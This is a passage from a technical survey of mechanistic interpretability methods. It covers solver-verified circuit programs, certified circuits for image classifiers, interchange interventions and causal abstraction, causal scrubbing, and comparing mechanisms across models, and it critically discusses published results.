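For circuits that a solver can't handle directly, such as those with softmax attention, Somani uses a surrogate, a small ReLU network trained to give the same answers. Somani had proposed this in January 2026 in *Symbolic Circuit Distillation* (2026), a project post about circuits from OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers. The procedure is:

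1. Choose a bounded domain, typically sequences of 5 to 10 tokens from a small alphabet.
2. Train the surrogate until it matches the circuit on every sequence in the domain.
3. Generate short Python programs from templates for counters, toggles, threshold detectors and small state machines.
4. Use a solver to prove that a program agrees with the surrogate, or to find an input on which they differ.

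A toggle program for quotation marks could look like this:

```
is_open = False
for token in sequence:
    if token == '"':
        is_open = not is_open
return is_open
```

On two tokens, it gives the same answers as the corrected program in the earlier example. Other templates could count quotation marks or store the most recent one. The researcher must supply the templates and the domain, so the method can test proposed explanations but does not discover what behaviour a circuit is responsible for.

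The post gives no success rates and describes larger circuits and longer inputs as open problems. In the later paper, Somani reports a verified program for counting brackets. For quotation marks, a program matched every example used to select it, but no program from the chosen templates was equivalent over the whole domain. On the sequence `!`, `"`, `!`, the program output a double quotation mark, while the surrogate and the function it imitated output a single one. A person would probably choose the double mark too, so the counterexample may show the function behaving oddly on an unusual input. It still proves that the program doesn't describe that behaviour correctly, though a program outside the templates might.

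An argument that uses a surrogate has to establish three equalities on the same domain:

```
model = circuit        circuit = surrogate        surrogate = program
```

The solver proves only the last one. The other two depend on running the networks and comparing their decisions. If researchers test only a sample of inputs, an error could remain on any input they didn't test. If they run the circuit on every input, they can conclude that it agrees with the program, but then they could have compared the two directly, without a surrogate or a solver.

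A surrogate also leaves out how the circuit works. It may agree with the circuit on every permitted input but have different edges and respond differently to disturbances, so proving that the surrogate is robust, or that one of its edges is necessary, would not prove the same of the circuit.

Checking only short sequences can also miss failures. For example, a check limited to 10 tokens would probably miss the OpenAI bracket circuit's errors on long nested lists.

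### Guarantees over a region of images

Image classifiers read pixel values that vary continuously, so researchers can't list all the inputs even within a small region. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, a paper for the ICLR conference, used the verifier α,β-CROWN to find circuits that stay close to the full network throughout such a region. The verifier computes bounds and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. The researchers define two kinds of robustness:

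- Input robustness: for every input within a small distance of the chosen images, the circuit's output differs from the network's by at most a tolerance δ. The components outside the circuit have fixed values, such as zero.
- Patching robustness: the circuit reads one of the chosen images, while the components outside it take any values that some input in a given region would produce. The difference must again be at most δ.

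To check input robustness, Hadad and colleagues join the original network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier then bounds the difference between the two outputs. To check patching robustness, they give the two halves separate inputs and use the original network's values for the components missing from the circuit.

The search starts with the whole network and considers one component at a time, removing it if the verifier can still certify the circuit without it. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same search with an ordinary test on the chosen images, usually three per circuit. They then used the verifier to check whether the resulting circuits were robust over the surrounding region.

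| Network | Components | Average size, ordinary / certified | Ordinary circuits found robust | Average time, ordinary / certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photos | 72 filters | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.2 seconds / 50 minutes |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.3 seconds / 10 minutes |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.1 seconds / 17 minutes |
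| TaxiNet, runway images | 8 filters | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds / 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits were robust, as the method requires. The percentages for ordinary circuits exclude the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time.

In the patching experiments, circuits found by setting the missing components to zero or to their averages were robust in 33% to 63% of cases. Certified searches took 3 to 90 minutes on average. On CIFAR-10, the certified circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters, so they hardly simplified the network.

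The ordinary search used no disturbed images, so sampling many points in the region would have been a stronger baseline. In the main tests on classifiers, a circuit fails if its score for the correct class differs from the network's by more than δ somewhere in the region, even if both still choose the same class. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the MNIST circuits to preserve half of the correct class's original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the circuits from the ordinary search passed.

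The size of the region matters too. When each MNIST pixel could change by 0.005, 46% of the ordinary circuits were robust, but none were robust when each pixel could change by 0.05. The circuits certified at 0.05 needed about 29 of the 31 neurons, so few could be removed.

*Certified Circuits*, an ICML paper, offers a different kind of guarantee. It repeatedly samples parts of the dataset and certifies that the decision to include a component is stable when the data change.

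### Four meanings of "minimal"

A proof that a circuit works doesn't show that every part of it is needed. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality with a small example. XOR gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and a network applies it to six components:

```
v1 = x2                v2 = v3 = x1
v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2    v6 = 0
```

The duplicates cancel, so the output is always x2. A circuit is faithful here if it also gives x2 for every input.

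| Kind | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | at least one component is essential | v1, v2, v3, v4, v5 |
| Locally minimal | removing any one component breaks the circuit | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit is smaller | v1 |

Somani's edge necessity corresponds to local minimality. A circuit can therefore pass that test and still contain two edges that cancel each other, as v2 and v3 do here. Two faithful circuits can also be disjoint, such as v1 alone and the pair v2 and v4.

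Removing components one by one leads to a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The XOR network doesn't meet this condition, since v1 alone is faithful but v1 and v2 together are not. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds if a circuit must have both kinds of robustness, the patching region includes the input region, and any combination of component values from different inputs could also occur on a single input. The last assumption is demanding because if two neurons always have equal values, combining the first neuron's value on one input with the second's value on another can give a pair that never occurs.

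When the condition holds, Hadad and colleagues can also look for the smallest possible circuit. They find groups of components whose removal breaks the network, because every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each group. If the groups are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, component 2 alone covers both. On MNIST, they searched groups of up to three neurons, which gave a lower limit on the circuit's size. Some of the circuits found by removing components one by one reached that limit, so no smaller faithful circuit exists in those cases.

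### "This path can never fire"

The main argument for formal methods is that many safety claims are universal, such as that no input in a domain activates a forbidden feature, that no route bypasses a guard, or that an edit removes a fault without changing any other answer. One test can refute such a claim, but successful tests can prove it only if they cover the whole domain. Rare failures, like those in Lee and colleagues' counting program, also matter more when an attacker is looking for them.

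For a simple neuron, the proof is short. If x1 and x2 can each be 0 or 1, a neuron that computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2.5) never fires, because the sum is at most 2. If the neuron also adds a third input x3, it fires when all three are 1. A claim that a neuron never fires is therefore meaningful only if it states which inputs it covers.

More computing power will not remove every such limit. In *The Computational Complexity of Formal Reasoning for Encoder-Only Transformers*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) proved that, for the encoder-only transformers theorists commonly study, no algorithm can always decide whether a given transformer accepts at least one input. They also identified practical settings in which an algorithm can decide this.

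Programs are easier to reason about than networks. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) translate the verification of C-RASP programs into a problem about Lustre, a language for processing streams of data, so that they can use existing Lustre checkers, which rely on SMT solvers. They learn the C-RASP program from examples, so researchers must show that a transformer behaves in the same way as the program before applying a proof about the program to the transformer.

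A correct solver can still prove the wrong statement if the formula it receives was mistranslated. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) addresses this problem for Verus, which verifies Rust programs. The solver must provide a certificate for each "unsatisfiable" answer, and separate programs check it. This establishes that the formula has no solution, but not that the formula was translated correctly. Another program therefore repeats the last stage of the translation from Verus's intermediate language and compares the result with the formula the solver received. Proofs about circuits have the same weakness, because an error in encoding an attention head could make the formula unsatisfiable even if the circuit and the program disagree. Somani's exhaustive runs can catch such an error if it changes a decision on a listed input.

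A circuit leaves out most of the model, which is the hardest objection to answer. A proof that no path in the circuit bypasses a guard does not rule out a bypass through an edge that the extraction deleted. Running the complete model on every input in a finite domain can show that it makes the same decisions as the circuit, but not that it uses the same paths. A proof about the complete model's paths would have to encode the whole model, and Somani could not encode even extracted circuits at GPT-2's size without first rebuilding the model.

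## Whether a model runs the program ascribed to it

A solver can prove that a program and a circuit give the same answers on every input in a domain, but the model may still reach those answers by different steps. Take a task with four letters, x1 to x4. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match (AABB) or neither does (ABCD), and "no" if only one does (AABC). Two programs for it are:

```
Program P                       Program Q
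left   = (x1 == x2)             first  = x1
right  = (x3 == x4)             answer = ((first == x2) == (x3 == x4))
answer = (left == right)
```

P stores whether the first pair matches, while Q stores the first letter and makes all the comparisons at the end. They give the same output for every input, so testing a network's outputs cannot show which one it follows.

Outputs can still rule a program out. Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, trained small transformers to copy strings of a's and b's, reverse them, or swap the two letters. Short RASP programs do all three at any length. The trained models failed almost completely once strings were longer than those in training, although on the copying and swapping tasks they usually wrote a correct beginning and then stopped too soon. They were therefore not running the general programs, yet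 tests at the training lengths alone would not have revealed this. (The reversal result is weaker evidence, because those models had one layer and the RASP program needs two.)

### Swapping values between runs

An interchange intervention can tell P from Q. It takes the value of one variable from a run on a source input and inserts it into a run on a base input. With AABC as the base and CCBB as the source, the programs respond differently:

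| Variable swapped | Value in base run | Value from source | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| `left` in P | true | true | no |
| `first` in Q | A | C | yes |

To test a network, researchers choose the part of its activations thought to hold the variable, copy that part from the source run into the base run, and let the base run finish. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the program predicts.

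The theory behind this test is causal abstraction. A program abstracts a network if some map translates the network's states into the program's states, and interventions on one have the same effect as matching interventions on the other. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that such agreement doesn't establish where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, divides the network's activations into separate blocks, one for each program variable and one for the rest.

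Features are usually directions rather than single neurons, so researchers often rotate the activations before dividing them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation by gradient descent, adjusting it until swaps have the effects the program predicts. Suppose it finds the direction (0.6, 0.8) in a space of two numbers. A base activation of (1, 0) has a component of 0.6 along that direction, and a source activation of (2, 1) has a component of 2. The swap replaces the base's 0.6 with 2 by adding 1.4 times the direction to the base, which gives (1.84, 1.12). The base's component at right angles to the direction stays the same.

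### A map that fits anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function instead of a rotation. They proved that any program for a task then abstracts any network that meets five conditions, at least for swaps between values that real inputs produce:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
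- The activations in every layer still identify the input exactly.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The program's steps fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Since the activations identify the input, a flexible enough map can compute `left` or `first` even if the network doesn't. After a swap, the map can also produce an activation that makes the later layers output the required answer. Palumbo and colleagues' reciprocal example had the same problem on a small scale.

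Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as extreme overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from data. But in their experiments, flexible maps learned from data often worked on new examples. They trained a small network on a version of the four-letter task that used lists of numbers instead of letters. Accuracy for programs that compare the pairs fell sharply in the third layer with rotations, but was nearly perfect in every layer with flexible maps. Flexible maps exceeded 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights.

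The researchers also tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on the name task. Flexible maps aligned a simple program perfectly with untrained models of every size. They also aligned it, less accurately, with two small trained models that can't do the task. A high IIA from a flexible map is therefore no evidence that a model runs the program, or even that it can do the task.

A failure to find an alignment is also ambiguous. Accuracy for a program like Q stayed near 50% with every kind of map, but the researchers suspect that their flexible map was too small to find one.

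The theorem does not apply if the map is restricted to rotations, but that restriction assumes that networks store variables along directions. Results from the 410-million-parameter Pythia model give this assumption some support, since simpler maps aligned better as training progressed, and rotations came close to a perfect score only at the end. However, *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps can also imitate a variable by linking features that have no causal connection in the model. In one case, a linear map more flexible than a rotation made a subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural.

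A program can match a network well without being the only one that does. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues showing that many algorithms can align with the same network.

### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a test that needs no learned map. A researcher states which parts of the network correspond to which steps of an explanation. The test then replaces activations in every way that should make no difference if the explanation is right, and measures how much the model's performance drops.

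Suppose a researcher's explanation is that component A checks whether x1 is above 3, B checks whether x2 is above 3, and D combines their results with "or", while x3 and component C don't matter. A's result is true on both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so when the model runs on the first input, the test can replace A's activation with the one from the second. It can also change the x2 and x3 that A reads, because A supposedly uses only x1. It replaces C's activation with one from a random input. The test makes all these replacements together and averages the results over many random choices.

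Interchange interventions usually change a variable's value and check whether the answer changes, while causal scrubbing keeps the claimed values the same and checks that performance doesn't change.

### What the usual account of induction leaves out

A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, applied the method to a model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. It measured the model's loss on web text, only at tokens after which induction often helps. The loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received a different text. The results below are shares of this 0.053 difference, so 100% would mean that an explanation preserves everything the heads contribute.

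The usual account makes three claims. The induction head's query comes only from the current token, its key only from the previous-token head, and its value only from the token it attends to. The researchers tested the claims separately and together, then revised them:

| Explanation | Query alone | Key alone | Value alone | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
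| Adds the first-layer heads' average attention to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Runs four first-layer heads unchanged for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treats three of those heads as copying the current token, for queries only | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The last explanation recovers less than the one before it, but it makes a more specific claim. Three first-layer heads often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. All copies have the same token vector, so attending to them has much the same effect as attending to the current token alone. (The post's introduction gives 89% for the refined account, a figure that matches none of these experiments.)

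Testing the claim that "the head looks for an earlier copy of the current token" required specifying everything the query could depend on, and the token's own vector was not nearly enough. The improvement from using three tokens suggests that the heads also respond to longer matches. In a passage that repeats "Dursley", for instance, the tokens "D" and "urs" both match before the model predicts "ley".

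Rousell's induction program in TLang implies the same three claims, so it would explain this small model no better than the usual account does.

The researchers relied on activation inspection throughout. They used attention maps to identify the two induction heads and the previous-token head, and later to find the heads that attend to repeated tokens. But the maps alone didn't show how much of the behaviour the original account missed.

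### What the percentages mean

Redwood Research also applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. According to their explanation, two heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. When the explanation also specified how each head gets its information, the scrubbed model recovered 72% of the original performance.

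A percentage of recovered loss is hard to judge without knowing what loss counts as 0%. Here, 0% was the loss of a very confident model scored against shuffled labels. At 72% recovered, the scrubbed model's loss was 1.22, which is worse than the 0.57 that a model would score by giving every string the same fixed probability of being balanced.

One of the researchers later wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret these percentages. They proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail. By that standard, Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit did well, because it led them to two kinds of error that the model makes.

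Causal scrubbing can also accept a wrong or incomplete explanation. If two properties always occur together in the data, it can't show which one a component detects. If an explanation omits a component that suppresses the right answer, as some components do in GPT-2 Small's name task, the scrubbed model may do better than it should. The basic method allows swaps only between values that the explanation treats as identical, so it can't test a claim about a continuous quantity by swapping nearly equal values.

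### Adding one in binary

Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026), in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, tested whether trained transformers learn a program that theorists had already written. The program adds 1 to a binary number and is in B-RASP, a version of RASP in which every value is true or false. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin had proved that a transformer can do this task with a number of parameters that grows only polynomially with the number of bits, but their proof doesn't show that training leads to the program.

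The program has three variables at each output position. `bit` is the input bit at that position, `carry` is 1 if every bit to its right is 1, and `output` is 1 if the other two differ. For 1011, which is 11 in decimal, it gives 1100, or 12:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `bit` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `carry` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `output` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with about 404,000 parameters on numbers of 8 to 24 bits. The models got every test number entirely right. For each variable, DAS then looked for a single direction at four places in the network. With 16-bit numbers, the IIA was:

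| | First attention layer | First MLP | Second attention layer | Second MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `bit` | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| `carry` | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| `output` | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.97 |

Chance is 0.5. Each variable scored highest where the researchers had expected it to, based on the program: `bit` after the first attention layer, `carry` after the first MLP and `output` after the second.

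The controls show that the rotations could not make every program fit every network. On an untrained network, the correct program scored 0.50 to 0.51. In a model trained to subtract 1, `bit` still scored 0.97, but `carry` and `output` fell to 0.54 and 0.52. `output` scored 0.52 with its rule changed to "and", and 0.54 with "or".

However, none of these controls is a program that gets the right answers by other steps. One such program finds the rightmost 0, changes it to 1, sets the bits after it to 0 and copies the rest. For 1011, it changes the second bit to 1 and the last two to 0, which also gives 1100. To rule this program out, researchers would have to look for a variable that holds the position of the rightmost 0.

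A high score for `output` after the last MLP is weak evidence about the algorithm, because copying the answer from one run to another should change the answer in any working network. A high score for `carry` is stronger evidence, since `carry` is an intermediate step. But at the first position of a 16-bit number, `carry` is 1 for only two of the 65,536 inputs. Lu and colleagues used pairs of inputs that differ in the variable, so every pair for that position includes one of the same two numbers.

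The program's three variables also leave out how the network gathers information about the lower bits. An MLP works on one position at a time, so attention must bring in this information before the first MLP can compute `carry`.

Lu and colleagues repeated the search at checkpoints throughout training. With 16-bit numbers, the model had memorised its training examples by about step 1,800 but did not get more than 99% of test numbers right until about step 18,600. The score for `bit` rose around step 14,500, the score for `carry` around step 16,000 and the score for `output` around step 17,200. The overall size of the weights had been falling gradually since about step 5,000 and did not change sharply when the model acquired each part of the algorithm.

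### Comparing two models without naming the program

Finding and testing a program for every model takes a lot of work. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two models use the same algorithm without first writing the algorithm down. They define two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

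Nobody can list all those networks, so their algorithm, Congruity, uses a sample:

1. Make variants of each model by altering components that don't affect the behaviour.
2. Take two variants of model 1 and one of model 2. Check whether the first variant's activations are at least as close to its sibling's as to the other model's. Count 1 if they are and 0 if not. The distance measures how poorly a linear function of one set of activations predicts the other.
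3. Do the same starting from model 2.
4. Repeat this n times, add up the counts to get s, and compute 1 − |s/n − 1|.

With 10 rounds, there are 20 comparisons. If siblings are always closer, s is 20 and the score is 0. If they are closer only half the time, s is 10 and the score is 1, because the activations don't distinguish the models. An s of 14 gives a score of 0.6.

The first test used a task with known solutions, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs for it, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates, and made 100 networks from each. Networks made from the same program had high scores. Networks made from different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with each other, while sorting networks averaged 0.01 with duplicate-finding networks.

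On the name task, Sun and Toneva compared two sizes of GPT-2 with Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Earlier circuit studies had found one mechanism in GPT-2 and another in Pythia. Average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva conclude that researchers could interpret a small Pythia model and apply the result to a large one. But models in the same family also share much of their design and training, which could make their activations similar even without a shared mechanism. Making the variants also required some interpretation first, to identify which components belonged to the circuit.

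A third experiment compared GPT-2's next-token predictions with its performance at naming parts of speech. The score was 0.48 over all tokens and significantly higher for closing brackets, closing quotation marks and punctuation that ends a sentence. The scores for articles and prepositions did not differ clearly from the average. This is consistent with the idea that predicting some punctuation depends mainly on grammar, but it doesn't identify the steps the model uses.

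Sun and Toneva also proved an upper bound on the distance between two explanations:

```
distance  ≤  κ1 + κ2 + d + slack
```

Here d is the distance between the models' activations, and each κ measures how much networks that implement the same explanation can differ. The slack covers differences in the models' outputs and anything about the circuits that the activations don't capture. If κ1 and κ2 are large, even identical activations don't guarantee that the explanations are equivalent. Both κ values grow when researchers allow more ways to map a network onto a program, and are largest when any map is allowed, as in Sutter and colleagues' theorem.

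### Networks with a known program

Researchers can score an interpretability method against a known answer on a compiled model, but not on a naturally trained network. For example, if a compiled program uses 10 of a network's 50 components and a method selects 12, including 8 of those 10, the method has found 80% of the circuit, and a third of its selections are wrong.

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that compiled networks are unusually tidy, which is a drawback. Semi-synthetic models are a compromise, since their weights come from training but the intended program is still known. Researchers train the network to follow that program, for example by making interchange interventions during training and penalising the network when a swap has the wrong effect. Sun and Toneva used a technique of this kind, which Gupta and colleagues published in 2024, to make their 600 networks for the ten-number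 task.

Sun and Toneva report that all of these networks were at least 96% accurate, so some may make mistakes that their programs would not. A method that relies on interchange interventions may do better on networks trained with such interventions than on ordinary ones. Since several programs can describe the same network, a method might also lose points for a valid description that differs from the source program.

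### Programs, probes and readers

Lu and colleagues compared several methods on the same model. Linear probes read all three variables from the activations with at least 97% accuracy, but interchange interventions using the probes' directions reached an IIA of only 0.68 to 0.82. Swapping selected neurons gave 0.59 to 0.73, and DAS reached 0.96 to 0.98 at the best locations.

This comparison favours DAS, because DAS learns its directions by maximising IIA while a probe learns only to classify. The result shows that a direction that works well for reading a variable may work poorly for changing it. All three methods took their variables from the B-RASP program, so the result doesn't show whether having a program helps.

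Lu and colleagues came closer to that comparison in a further experiment. They trained sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features with few active at once, without using any information about the program. Among the 1,024 features at each location, the best match for each program variable had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with it and lay close to the direction DAS had found. The autoencoders therefore learned these features from the activations alone. But the researchers used the program to pick them out of the 1,024, and they relied on DAS for evidence that the model uses those directions.

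IIA, recovered loss and Congruity scores don't measure whether a program helps anyone understand a model. To test this, researchers could give one group of readers an extracted program and another group attention maps and probes for the same model, then ask both groups to predict the model's answers on unfamiliar inputs. The D-RASP program for nested brackets would suit this test, with illegal strings such as "ba" among the inputs.
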